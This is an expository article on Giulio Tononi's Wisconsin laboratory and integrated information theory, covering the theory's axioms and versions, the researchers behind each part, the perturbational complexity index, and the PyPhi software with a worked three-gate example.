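# Giulio Tononi's Wisconsin lab and the researchers who developed integrated information theory

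## What is Tononi's Wisconsin group, and what theory did it build?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since the 1990s, mostly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to IIT, an experience is identical to a certain kind of causal organisation. In principle, anyone who knew exactly how the parts of a system affect one another could calculate whether the system is conscious, how much, and in what way. Tononi starts by listing what seems true of every possible experience, then asks what a physical system would have to be like to have matching properties. Other neuroscientists more often start from brain functions, such as attention or memory, and ask which of them come with experience.

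### The laboratory

Tononi runs the laboratory with Chiara Cirelli, and much of its work is on sleep. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sleep Researchers Walking Conversations Help Foster Research Breakthroughs* (2017) reports that the two met in 1984 at the University of Pisa's medical school, where Tononi was a psychiatry resident and Cirelli was a student working in his sleep laboratory. Tononi was at The Neurosciences Institute from 1990 to 2000, first in New York and then in San Diego, where Cirelli later joined him. They moved to Madison in 2001, and by 2017 they had more than 20 researchers there.

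Their joint contribution to sleep science is the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which holds that learning strengthens the connections between neurons during the day and sleep scales them back. The hypothesis is independent of IIT, but sleep matters to both, because a theory of consciousness has to explain why consciousness disappears in dreamless sleep while a healthy brain stays active.

The group has used several names. In 2026 its website uses the name Cirelli-Tononi Lab, but other copies of the site use Center for Sleep and Consciousness, and the contact address still begins with "csc". The Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness, which Tononi has directed since 2016, has a separate site and includes researchers from the neurology department. It appears to be a wider institute that contains the laboratory, although people at Wisconsin have often used the names interchangeably.

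Private foundations pay for much of the work on IIT. In *Integrated Information Theory* (2025), Tononi and Boly acknowledge support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation and a fellowship named for the Fries family. The front page of the group's reference wiki, *Integrated Information Theory* (Hendren, Grasso and Juel), also lists public funders, including the US National Institutes of Health and Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency has also supported Tononi's research on consciousness.

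Tononi also has a financial interest in the company Intrinsic Powers, sits on its board, and shares patent rights with the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a co-founder, says the company's purpose is to build a device that detects consciousness in brain-injured patients who cannot signal. Koch is also chief scientist of the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, whose *Giulio Tononi, M.D., Ph.D* page lists Tononi on its advisory board. These ties connect the theory's inventor with a leading advocate, a funder and a company with a possible product. Tononi and Boly disclose the company and the patents. The ties do not make any result wrong, but they are a good reason to want replication by people without these connections.

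### The theory

Boly is a neurologist at Wisconsin, and the overview that she and Tononi first posted in October 2025, and later revised, gives the theory in its present form. They begin from the fact that experience exists and add five axioms, properties that they take to hold of every conceivable experience:

- *Intrinsicality*: an experience exists for itself, from within.
- *Information*: it is specific, this experience and no other.
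- *Integration*: it is a whole. A person looking at a bedroom does not have one experience of the left side and a separate one of the right.
- *Exclusion*: it is definite, containing what it contains and nothing more.
- *Composition*: it has a structure of parts and relations, such as a hand lying on a book.

Each axiom becomes a postulate, a matching requirement on a physical system. Tononi and Boly state the postulates in terms of cause-effect power, meaning how much the present state of some units constrains the system's previous and next states. An experimenter would measure this power by setting the units to every possible state and recording what follows. The results form a transition probability matrix, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state. The rest of the calculation uses only this matrix and the system's current state.

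Two light switches, A and B, are wired so that at every tick of a clock, each moves to the position the other just had. If A is up and B is down, the next state is certain to be A down and B up. If the wire from B to A is cut and a coin toss decides A's next position instead, B behaves as before, but the probability that the pair reaches the right next state falls from 1 to 1/2. Integrated information measures this kind of loss. A system can usually be cut in many ways, so the theory uses the cut that makes the least difference, called the minimum-information partition, on the principle that a system is no more unified than the weakest connection between its parts. Every possible cut between the two switches lowers the probability of the right next state, so the pair has integrated information above zero.

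By contrast, suppose two switches are in separate rooms and each stays in its current position, on or off. As a pair they have no integrated information, because separating them changes nothing in the table. Adding a thousand more such switches would not create any.

In the current version, IIT 4.0, the symbol for a system's integrated information is φ<sub>s</sub>. A complex is a set of units with a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than any overlapping set, and according to IIT only complexes are conscious. The linked pair qualifies as a complex because neither switch alone influences its own next position. The units can be larger than the smallest parts available. In a brain, they might be groups of neurons over some tens of milliseconds, if that level of detail, or grain, gives the highest φ<sub>s</sub>.

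The last step, composition, is to work out what the present state of each subset of the complex's units implies about the past and future of the complex. For example, if switch A is up, then B was up a moment ago and will be up a moment from now. That cause and effect together form a causal distinction, and overlapping distinctions form relations. All the distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure. IIT identifies this structure with the experience, and its shape with what the experience is like. The sum of the φ values of the structure's parts is capital Φ, the quantity of consciousness.

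These structures grow so fast as units are added that nobody can do the full calculation for a brain. A complex of *n* two-state units can have at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 distinctions and 2<sup>(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)</sup> − 1 relations. For ten units, the limit is 1,023 distinctions, and the limit on relations has 308 digits.

A sceptic could object to the theory at two points. The first is the step from axioms to postulates, which is not a deduction. Tononi and Boly add further assumptions: that a real world exists outside experience, that it consists of finitely many smallest units, and that among overlapping candidates only the one that exists "the most" really exists. A reader could accept all five axioms and reject the last of these assumptions. The second is the result for small systems. Taken literally, it means that the linked switches have a tiny experience. Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa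 Albantakis and Tononi accepted this kind of conclusion in 2014, writing that "simple systems can be minimally conscious". Tononi and Boly now describe minuscule complexes as "ontological dust" that would not be conscious in any meaningful way, although the calculation still gives them a value above zero.

IIT offers an explanation of why widespread damage to the cerebellum does not directly affect consciousness, even though the cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. According to Tononi and Boly, the cerebellum cannot form a large complex because its small zones work largely independently and signals pass through them in one direction. The back of the cortex has a dense lattice of connections, which should give it high φ<sub>s</sub>. They therefore predict that the main complex lies mostly there and leaves out many prefrontal areas, though they acknowledge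 that this is controversial.

### The versions

The theory's earliest ideas predate the Madison lab. On the IIT Wiki, the group traces the theory to a 1994 paper by Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman, who proposed a measure called neural complexity. This measure is high when small groups of neurons behave fairly independently while large groups do not. In 1998 Tononi and Edelman published the "dynamic core hypothesis", which included some elements of IIT.

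Tononi alone published the first version of IIT proper, in 2004, as "an information integration theory of consciousness". IIT 2.0 followed in 2008. David Balduzzi worked out much of its mathematics with Tononi in two papers. The first, in 2008, made integrated information depend on a system's current state, and the second, in 2009, represented experiences as geometric shapes. IIT 3.0 came out in 2014, with Oizumi and Albantakis as joint first authors, and added the requirement that a conscious system have definite borders. The 2023 paper on IIT 4.0 has sixteen authors, with Albantakis first and Tononi last. It introduced a new measure of information and an explicit treatment of causal relations.

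The meaning of Φ has changed as the theory developed, so a Φ value means little unless the version of the theory is given. In 2004, Φ measured the information that a system could integrate across its weakest link, which is closer to what φ<sub>s</sub> measures today. Φ is now a sum over the whole cause-effect structure.

### The people

Most of Tononi's doctoral students have not worked on IIT. *Curriculum Vitae* (Tononi, 2024) lists twelve PhD students for whom he was major professor. Of the thesis topics it gives, only Erik Hoel's and William Mayner's are about the theory, and most of the others concern sleep or brain stimulation. Postdoctoral researchers did much of the theoretical work. The CV does not list Balduzzi as a student or a postdoc.

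Hoel was a doctoral student from 2011 to 2016 and wrote his thesis on causal emergence, the idea that a coarser description of a system can have stronger causal relations than a finer one. He then worked as a postdoc at Columbia University. It is unclear whether he still holds an academic post. The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University lists him as a research assistant professor, but Nautilus' *Erik Hoel* page describes that post as a former one, and Waking Up's *Erik Hoel* page calls him a "former academic". He writes a newsletter, *The Intrinsic Perspective*, and has become a critic of the theory he trained in.

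Mayner, the lead developer of the group's PyPhi software, was a doctoral student from 2016 to 2023. The Center for Sleep and Consciousness' page *William G. P. Mayner, PhD* still lists him as a graduate student, so it doesn't give his current post.

Albantakis has stayed longer than any other theorist in the group. She studied physics in Munich and completed a PhD in computational neuroscience in Barcelona in 2011, researching how networks of neurons make decisions. According to the Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Larissa Albantakis, PhD* page, she arrived in Madison in 2012. She started her own research group there in 2022 and is an assistant professor of psychiatry.

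Oizumi is closely associated with IIT 3.0, but he spent only two years in Tononi's laboratory. He came after a PhD at the University of Tokyo and was a visiting researcher from October 2011 to October 2013, while holding a fellowship at Japan's RIKEN institute. Tononi counts him among the postdocs. According to the Oizumi Lab's *Masafumi Oizumi* page, he has been an associate professor at the University of Tokyo since 2019.

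William Marshall is a statistician with a PhD from the University of Waterloo in Canada. He has worked on IIT with the Wisconsin group since 2014, as a postdoc until 2019. He now chairs the department of mathematics and statistics at Brock University, according to the university's *William Marshall* page. Matteo Grasso joined as a postdoc in 2018 and was still listed as one by Tononi in 2024. He is one of the three main writers of the IIT Wiki and taught at the group's 2025 summer school.

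Koch is the group's best-known ally outside Wisconsin. He was a professor at the California Institute of Technology until 2013 and later president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, where he is now a researcher again. He has written papers with Tononi and several books for general readers, and has done much to publicize IIT.

### The experimental side

Since nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, Tononi and his collaborators looked for something they could measure. In a first result, published in *Science* in 2005, Marcello Massimini and colleagues, including Tononi, stimulated one area of the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and recorded the response with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). In awake people, the pulse set off a sequence of waves that travelled to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep, the initial response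 was stronger but died out quickly and did not spread.

In 2013 Adenauer Casali and colleagues turned this into a number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They recorded the brain's response to the pulse and ran it through a compression algorithm. A response that stays in one place or is the same everywhere compresses well and gives a low index. The index is high only when activity spreads widely and varies across place and time.

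Silvia Casarotto and colleagues published the main validation of the index in 2016. Their benchmark group was 150 people, healthy or brain-injured but able to communicate, who could confirm whether they had been conscious. One cutoff separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error, but this result overstates the index's accuracy somewhat because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same 150 people. The index also exceeded the cutoff in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite behavioural signs of awareness. It was high in 9 of 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Those nine may be conscious without being able to show it, but there was no independent way to check.

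PCI summarises how complicated the scalp signal is after one kind of pulse. Tononi and Boly call it a "crude proxy" for the brain's capacity for integrated information, and it does not measure Φ. Calculating Φ would require the transition probability matrix of the relevant units and a search for the right grain, the borders of the complex and the minimum-information partition. PCI involves no partition and identifies no complex, so two brains with the same PCI could differ in Φ. PCI's success supports the broad idea that consciousness needs brain activity that is both widespread and varied. A scientist could accept that idea and use PCI at the bedside while rejecting IIT's axioms and its identification of experience with a cause-effect structure.

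## Who worked out which parts of the theory?

In neuroscience, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, and the last author usually heads the laboratory. Tononi is the last author of nearly all the papers that built IIT's mathematics. Readers can therefore use the order of names to compare the contributions of his students and postdocs, but can learn little from it about how much of each idea was his. Some papers also list several authors as equal contributors without specifying who derived which equation.

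### IIT 3.0

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi presented the 2014 version in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's page on Albantakis's research group lists her and Oizumi as joint first authors and describes her work with Tononi as essential to the formalism. This is her own group's account, and it does not specify what she and Oizumi each contributed.

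Their paper was the first to state the axioms and postulates explicitly. IIT 2.0 had evaluated only a system's causes, and version 3.0 brought effects back in. It also gave a complete procedure:

1. For each subset of units, work out how its present state constrains the system's past and future states.
2. Cut the subset into parts and measure how much those constraints change. The result is small φ. A subset with φ above zero specifies what version 3.0 calls a "concept".
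3. Collect all the concepts into one structure.
4. Cut the whole system, work out the structure again, and measure the distance between the two structures. The distance across the least damaging cut is capital Φ.

They compared probability distributions using the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if each were a heap of earth.

Oizumi and colleagues also built a feedforward network, one whose signals never loop back, that behaved exactly like a conscious complex although its own Φ was zero. Hoel later made examples of this kind central to his argument against the theory. The three researchers acknowledged that their calculation was not feasible beyond about a dozen elements, that they had not explained why space or colour feels the way it does, and that their examples assumed the finest grain was the right one. The group spent much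 of the next decade on the last two problems.

### The parts of IIT 4.0

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) marks the first eight of its sixteen authors as equal contributors. Those eight are in alphabetical order, from Albantakis to Alireza Zaeemzadeh, so Albantakis may come first only because of her surname. The references are a better guide than the byline to who worked out each part, because they show that most of the new parts came from earlier papers with shorter bylines.

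One of these parts is the measure of information. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*, asked how much a signal conveys to a receiver who cannot inspect the wire that carried it. Their answer is the intrinsic difference:

ID = max [ *p* × log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*q*) ]

Here *p* is the probability of a particular state given the signal, *q* is its probability by chance, and the maximum is over all possible states. The unit is the "ibit", short for intrinsic bit. A wire that always transmits one of two symbols correctly has *p* = 1 and *q* = 1/2, which gives 1 ibit. A wire that is right 88% of the time gives 0.88 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.76), or about 0.72 ibits.

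The measure differs most from ordinary information theory when someone adds noise. Suppose seven wires carrying pure noise join the perfect one, and the receiver sees only a single character that combines all eight. An engineer who can design a code for the channel can still recover one bit. A receiver who has to read each character on its own will see the right one only once in 128 times, and the intrinsic difference falls to about 0.008 ibits.

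Barbosa and colleagues proved that only one formula, apart from a constant multiplier, meets three conditions they derived from IIT's postulates. This constrains the theory, but a critic can still reject the conditions. One of them requires that adding noise with *m* equally likely states divide the information by exactly *m*, which is far from self-evident.

William Marshall led the work on φ<sub>s</sub>, the integrated information of a whole system. In *System Integrated Information* (2023), he and his colleagues measured the information lost when a system is cut by replacing the chance probability *q* with the probability that remains after the cut. The pair of linked switches loses 1 ibit when one wire is cut.

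They also changed how to find the minimum-information partition. They divide the loss from each cut by the number of possible connections it severs, and choose the cut with the lowest result. Without this step, the search would tend to cut off single units, and could miss the weak point between two large groups joined by only a few connections.

Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues set out the account of causal distinctions in *Mechanism Integrated Information* (2021). Andrew Haun and Tononi introduced causal relations in 2019, in their paper on the experience of space. Distinctions overlap only if their causes or effects include the same unit in the same state. Albantakis and colleagues later revised the measure so that a relation can never be stronger than its weakest distinction. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi studied the highest values that distinctions and relations can reach, and found that subsets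 sharing units cannot all reach their maximum at once.

These changes also altered Φ. Albantakis and colleagues explain in an appendix to their 2022 preprint that Φ in version 3.0 counted only the parts of the structure that the minimum partition affected.

| Symbol | IIT 3.0 | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Change in one subset's causes and effects when it is cut | Same idea with a new measure, for distinctions and relations |
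| φ<sub>s</sub> | Not used | Loss when the whole system is cut; identifies the complex |
| Φ | Distance between the intact and the cut structure; identifies the complex and gives the quantity of consciousness | Sum of the φ values of all distinctions and relations; gives only the quantity of consciousness |

In the 2023 paper, Albantakis and colleagues designed three circuits, each with three two-state units, that count eight coins before opening a gate. The circuits behave identically and step through equivalent cycles of eight internal states, but their wiring differs. The first two are equally unified, each with a φ<sub>s</sub> of 2 ibits, but Φ, which IIT 4.0 treats as the quantity of consciousness, is 21.01 in one and 3.64 in the other. The third has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero because signals run only one way, from one unit to the other two.

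These numbers may change, because Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, added a requirement that a system leave open some alternatives to its next state. They argue that a unit which always keeps its current state makes no difference to itself, since nothing else could have happened. They therefore cap φ<sub>s</sub> at −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the state the system specifies, so the cap is zero when *p* is 1. For a single unit that usually keeps its state, φ<sub>s</sub> now peaks at about 0.43 ibits, when the unit keeps its state about 74% of the time.

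The linked switches and coin counters, the theory's own illustrations, are fully deterministic, so under the revision they all have a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero at the grain of their individual units. Barbosa's uniqueness proof still holds for the intrinsic difference, but it did not settle how to build φ<sub>s</sub> from that measure.

### Choosing the level of detail

Hoel's main contribution while at Wisconsin was to the problem of grain, or how finely to describe a system. In a 2013 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Hoel (first author), Albantakis and Tononi argued for causal emergence, in which a coarser description of a system gains causal relations. Many people assume that the finest description captures all of them, so that a coarser one can only lose some.

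They measured causal strength by effective information. To calculate it, an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the probabilities of the states that follow each one. Effective information is the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of the average of these probability distributions, minus the average of their individual entropies. It is high when each state reliably leads to a different next state.

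In an example system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead at random to one of those three, and state 4 always leads to itself.

- *Fine description.* Averaged over all four starting states, each state follows with probability 1/4, so the average effect has an entropy of 2 bits. The effects of states 1 to 3 have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub>(3), or 1.58 bits each, and the effect of state 4 has none, which makes an average of 1.19. Effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.
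- *Coarse description.* Merge states 1 to 3 into one state. Both remaining states now always lead back to themselves. The average effect has an entropy of 1 bit and the individual effects have none, so effective information is 1 bit.

The coarse description wins because merging removes the noise among the first three states.

A critic can reply that this result comes from the rule of setting all states equally often. Under that rule, an experimenter puts the system in state 4 half of the time in the coarse description, but only a quarter of the time in the fine one. Suppose the experimenter keeps the four original states but sets state 4 half of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. The average effect then has an entropy of 1.79 bits, the individual effects average 0.79, and the difference is exactly 1 bit. In this example, changing how often each state is set produces the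 whole gain without merging any states.

Hoel replied in a 2017 paper, *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, by comparing a system to a noisy communication channel. Such a channel carries its full capacity only if the sender chooses the inputs well, and Hoel argues that a coarse description is a way of choosing them, much like an error-correcting code. This comparison makes causal emergence more intelligible, but it also weakens the claim, since the fine-grained system already had the full capacity. In 2022 Hoel and Renzo Comolatti reported that more than a dozen other measures of causation also show cases of causal emergence, which is good evidence that the effect is not a quirk of one formula.

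The dispute matters for IIT because IIT also treats all of a system's states as equally likely. Albantakis and colleagues justify this by saying that what a system is for itself cannot depend on the frequencies an observer records. Someone who rejects this reasoning has grounds to doubt IIT's values at every grain.

The 2013 result was not yet about consciousness, because effective information involves no partition. Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi connected it to consciousness in 2016 by showing that Φ, as version 3.0 defined it, can be higher for groups of units than for the units themselves. In 2018 Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi considered another way to form a large unit, which they called black-boxing. They looked only at a group's inputs and outputs and ignored what went on inside, as an engineer might treat a chip, instead of averaging over the group. Black boxes can share more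 inputs and outputs than their small components do, which can raise Φ.

Marshall was also first author of "Intrinsic units" (2024), which brought the search for the right grain into IIT 4.0. According to the IIT Wiki, he and his colleagues again found simple simulated systems in which large units have more cause-effect power than small ones. The 2023 paper had already set the condition that a group counts as a unit only if it is more integrated than anything that could be built from a part of it. Albantakis and colleagues warn that without this condition, a theorist could "make something out of nothing" by grouping unconnected parts.

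The 2026 revision gives large units a further advantage. In Hoel's example, merging states helps by removing noise. Mayner and colleagues point out that grouping can also add uncertainty, because many small-scale arrangements that count as the same large-scale state may lead to different results. A nearly deterministic system could therefore have little integrated information at the finest grain and more at a coarser one.

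### Causation and the character of experience

Albantakis led the group's work on why integrated systems might evolve. In 2014 she, Arend Hintze, Koch, Christoph Adami and Tononi simulated the evolution of "animats", small networks of logic gates that had to catch or avoid falling blocks in a game resembling Tetris. As the animats adapted, their networks gained concepts and integrated information, especially in games that required remembering a sequence. This result depends on the animats having few sensors and internal parts, because a feedforward network with unlimited parts could produce the same behaviour.

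In 2019 Albantakis, Marshall, Hoel and Tononi adapted the mathematics to identify what caused a particular event, such as which inputs made a neuron fire. They compared what happened with all the alternatives and measured how strongly each set of units contributed.

In a 2021 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, joint first authors Matteo Grasso (listed first) and Albantakis argue against the view that nothing is left to explain once each neuron's firing has a cause. They argue that this view confuses predicting what will happen with establishing what caused it. Knowing how every neuron behaves may be enough for prediction, but a pair of neurons may have a joint effect that neither has alone.

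Haun and Tononi's 2019 paper on space is the group's most developed attempt to explain why an experience feels as it does. They began with introspection, observing that even an empty visual field seems to consist of countless overlapping spots. Two spots can partly overlap, one can include another, and overlapping spots can fuse into a larger one. They then simulated units linked to their neighbours in a grid and found that the grid's cause-effect structure had corresponding relations.

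Albantakis and colleagues illustrate how this could work with a row of three units, *a*, *b* and *c*. Their system has effects on each unit alone, on the pairs *ab* and *bc*, and on all three together, but no separate effect on *ac*. The two pairs overlap at *b*, and the triplet includes both pairs, which is enough to place *b* between *a* and *c*. Without effects on the pairs, the system could pick out the units one by one or all at once, but could not order them.

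In 2021, Grasso, Haun and Tononi compared such a grid with a network that had no sideways connections. Both could locate a stimulus and direct an eye towards it equally well, but only the grid had the structure that the theory identifies with extended space. The theory therefore predicts that changing the connections should warp experienced space even if the neurons' activity stays the same.

Chen Song, Haun and Tononi had tested a related idea in 2017. They repeatedly flashed two points at the same moment, which was meant to strengthen the links between the neurons responding to them. Afterwards, participants saw the points as closer together. The effect spread to neighbouring untrained locations and was much weaker when the two points were very near or very far apart. This fits the claim that sideways connections shape perceived distance. It is weaker support for IIT, since a neuroscientist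 who thinks those connections merely process spatial information could expect the same result.

IIT also implies that silent neurons contribute to experience. Albantakis and colleagues calculated a Φ of 22.26 for a network of five active and inactive units. Switching one active unit off lowered Φ only somewhat and left the number of distinctions at 23. Disabling the unit, so that it could not switch on, reduced the distinctions to 14 and Φ to 3.35. By the same reasoning, a grid of silent but working neurons could support an experience of empty space.

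Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi extended the approach to time in 2025. They used grids whose connections run in one direction, and argued that the feeling of time flowing belongs to the structure of a single present state rather than to a process unfolding in clock time.

Mayner, Bjørn Juel and Tononi addressed perception in 2024. They argue that a stimulus only triggers an experience, and that the system's internal connections supply its meaning. They propose to measure how meaningful an environment is to a system by the variety of structures that typical stimuli trigger.

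### Oizumi and Albantakis in their own groups

After IIT 3.0, Oizumi worked on measures that researchers could apply to recordings of real brains. A recording contains only the states that happened to occur, which is too little for the full calculation. In *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (2016), he and his colleagues start with how much a system's present state reveals about its past one. Their measure, Φ*, is the amount of this information that a decoder would lose if it treated the system's parts as independent. Φ* lies between zero and the information in the whole system, whereas earlier practical measures could fall outside this range. It also has an explicit formula for normally distributed data.

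Oizumi, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Shun-ichi Amari published a more general framework the same year, based on information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space. They choose which connections between the parts to remove, then find the model without those connections that is closest to the real system. The distance to that model measures how much the removed connections matter. Several established measures differ only in which connections they remove. None of these quantities is the Φ of IIT 3.0 or 4.0, because they rely on statistical patterns in observed activity, which an unrecorded common input could create without any causal link between the parts.

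In Tokyo, Oizumi has worked with Jun Kitazono on faster ways to find minimum partitions and complexes. They have also looked for strongly interconnected cores in a map of the mouse brain's wiring. Oizumi's group also compares the structure of different people's colour experiences. They collect judgements of how similar pairs of colours look, then match two people's patterns without assuming that one person's red corresponds to the other's.

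Albantakis's own group in Madison also studies subjects outside IIT. The University of Wisconsin-Madison page lists computational psychiatry, schizophrenia, artificial life and decision-making alongside causation and consciousness. She has also continued to develop the theory without Tononi as a co-author. In 2023 she, Robert Prentner and Ian Durham extended the measure for subsets of units to small quantum systems such as quantum logic gates. Their result covers only that part of the calculation, and it is still unresolved whether IIT as a whole is compatible with quantum mechanics.

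## Where did PyPhi come from, and what has the group calculated?

PyPhi is a free Python software package that carries out IIT's calculations on small systems. Most of the Φ values the group has published since 2018 depend on it or on code derived from it.

### From Matlab to Python

IIT 3.0 is laborious to apply by hand, even for a system of three units, because a researcher has to repeat the analysis of every subset for each cut of that system.

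The group first automated this work in Matlab, another programming language. PyPhi's page in the Python Package Index, the standard catalogue of Python software, credits that project to Albantakis, Oizumi, A. Hashmi, A. Nere, U. Olcese, P. Rana and B. Shababo. Albantakis is still the contact for the Matlab code.

Mayner led development of the Python version as a graduate student. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology* in July 2018, following a preprint in December 2017. Albantakis, Graham Findlay, Robert Marchman and Tononi were the other co-authors. Findlay was in the same neuroscience training programme as Mayner, while Marshall, Albantakis and Marchman were in the psychiatry department. They thank Hoel, among other early users, for feedback.

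In the 2023 dissertation *Integrated Information Theory: Theoretical Developments & Empirical Applications*, Mayner calls Albantakis and Marshall "invaluable mentors, collaborators, and friends". Mayner also writes that PyPhi was crucial for developing and testing the ideas behind IIT 4.0. Mayner is PyPhi's lead developer, but there is also independent evidence for this assessment. By March 2019, four years before the IIT 4.0 paper, Findlay's copy of the code had a branch named "iit-4.0", which Albantakis and Tononi used for their 2019 paper *Causal Composition*.

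In November 2026 the latest release of PyPhi in the Python Package Index, where people usually install it from, was still version 1.2.0, which uses the 2014 definition of Φ from IIT 3.0. Version 2.0 computes IIT 4.0 and keeps IIT 3.0 as an option, but in July 2026 PyPhi's GitHub page still described it as in development.

### Three gates, step by step

Mayner and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on an example from the IIT 3.0 paper, a network of three logic gates that each take the other two as inputs. A is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one input is on. B is an AND gate, which turns on if both are on, and C is an XOR gate, which turns on if exactly one is on. They analyse the state (1,0,0), in which A is on and B and C are off.

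The gates are deterministic, so the transition probability matrix has a single next state, with probability 1, for each current state:

| Current state (A, B, C) | Next state (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

PyPhi first works out what the present state of each subset implies about the previous and next states. For example, A is an OR gate that is now on, so at least one of its inputs must have been on. This rules out (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) as the previous state. IIT starts by treating all eight possible previous states as equally likely, so each of the remaining six has a probability of 1/6. Mayner and colleagues call this set of probabilities a cause repertoire, and the equivalent for the next state an effect repertoire.

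PyPhi next searches over partitions. One example is the effect of all three gates on all three gates. From (1,0,0), the next state is certain to be (0,0,1). PyPhi cuts the connections in every permitted way, replaces each severed input with random noise, and measures how much the prediction changes.

The least damaging cut removes both inputs to B. An AND gate with two random inputs turns on a quarter of the time, so the prediction becomes (0,0,1) with probability 3/4 and (0,1,1) with probability 1/4. The cut therefore moves a quarter of the probability to a state that differs by one gate, so φ is 1/4. Removing both inputs to C would give a difference of 1/2, because C would then be off half of the time. Removing both inputs to A would give 3/4.

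PyPhi repeats this search for each subset and each group of units that the subset might constrain. It keeps the subset's most irreducible cause and most irreducible effect, and the subset's φ is the smaller of their two φ values. For A alone, φ is 1/6.

Six of the seven subsets (A, B, C, AB, BC and ABC) have a φ above zero and so specify concepts. AC does not, because A and C have no joint effect that a cut could destroy. B is the only gate that takes input from both, and since C is off, B will be off at the next step whatever A's state.

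Finally, PyPhi tests the system as a whole. It divides the gates into two parts, cuts the connections from one part to the other in one direction only, and recalculates all the concepts. Three gates allow six such cuts. The cut that changes the structure least removes the connections from A and B to C, and the resulting distance is the system's Φ, 1.92. No smaller set of the gates has a higher Φ, so ABC is a complex.

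These are all IIT 3.0 values. Under the group's 2026 revision, ABC would have a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero at the grain of single gates, because the gates are deterministic.

### Why the software stops at about a dozen units

PyPhi's running time grows in proportion to *n* × 53<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of units, so each added unit multiplies the running time by more than 50. Mayner and colleagues say this limits the analysis in practice to systems of about 10 to 12 units.

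They timed the search for the main complex in rings of gates, using 32 processor cores. Three gates took about a second, five took 16 seconds, and seven took 2.75 hours. The time rose about 600-fold from five gates to seven, or 25-fold per added gate. That is less than expected from the formula, probably because each gate in a ring is connected only to its neighbours. PyPhi can skip many calculations when connections are missing.

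One of these shortcuts also explains why IIT assigns zero integrated information to feedforward networks, in which signals pass from one part to another and never return. A cut that blocks signals in the return direction removes no connections, so it changes nothing. Because Φ is measured at the least damaging cut, PyPhi gives any such network a Φ of zero without further calculation.

The 2018 version also has two optional approximations:

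- *Cut one.* PyPhi tests only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, which reduces their number from about 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 2*n*. The search might miss the least damaging cut, so the answer can be too high but never too low. For seven gates, the time fell from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes. For three gates nothing changes, because every cut separates a single gate anyway.
- *No new concepts.* Cutting a system occasionally creates a concept that the intact system lacked. By default PyPhi looks for these, but this option ignores them. Mayner and colleagues describe the result as often accurate, although it can be wrong in either direction.

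Both options make it easier to survey many small systems, though neither makes the calculation feasible for a brain. Researchers have also compared them with the exact calculation. In the 2019 paper *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, André Sevenius Nilsen, Bjørn Juel and Marshall analysed 2,032 random networks of three to six units. The average Φ under IIT 3.0 was 0.015 for three units and 0.386 for six, so the three-gate example, at 1.92, is far from typical.

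PyPhi originally handled only units with two states. *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (2020) extended the calculation to units with three or more states, such as a gene that can be off, weakly active or strongly active. The extension makes the models more realistic but increases the number of states to search.

### Is Φ defined for real systems at all?

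Computing power is not the only obstacle to calculating Φ. In April 2026, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues argued in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. They also praised the theory's account of spatial experience and defended the theory against the complaint that it implies consciousness is widespread in matter.

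Their main objection is that, at many grains, the probability of a system's next state depends on its history as well as its present state. The calculation needs the probability of each next state given the present state alone, and IIT requires the calculation at every possible grain to find the one with the highest value. If a researcher describes a group of neurons only as active or quiet, for example, whether the group will be active in the next moment may depend on how long it has been active already. There is then no single transition probability matrix to give to PyPhi.

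One possible fix is to treat all past histories as equally likely, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the answer does not always converge as the histories get longer. They also note a problem with continuous quantities, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. IIT starts from equally likely states, but probability cannot be spread evenly over a range without fixed limits.

They also object when researchers describe measures such as PCI as approximations of Φ rather than proxies for it, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a known limit on the error.

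PyPhi's creators had already given a related warning in 2018. They wrote that the analysis is meaningful only for systems without this kind of memory, and that a matrix estimated from brain recordings was not guaranteed to qualify.

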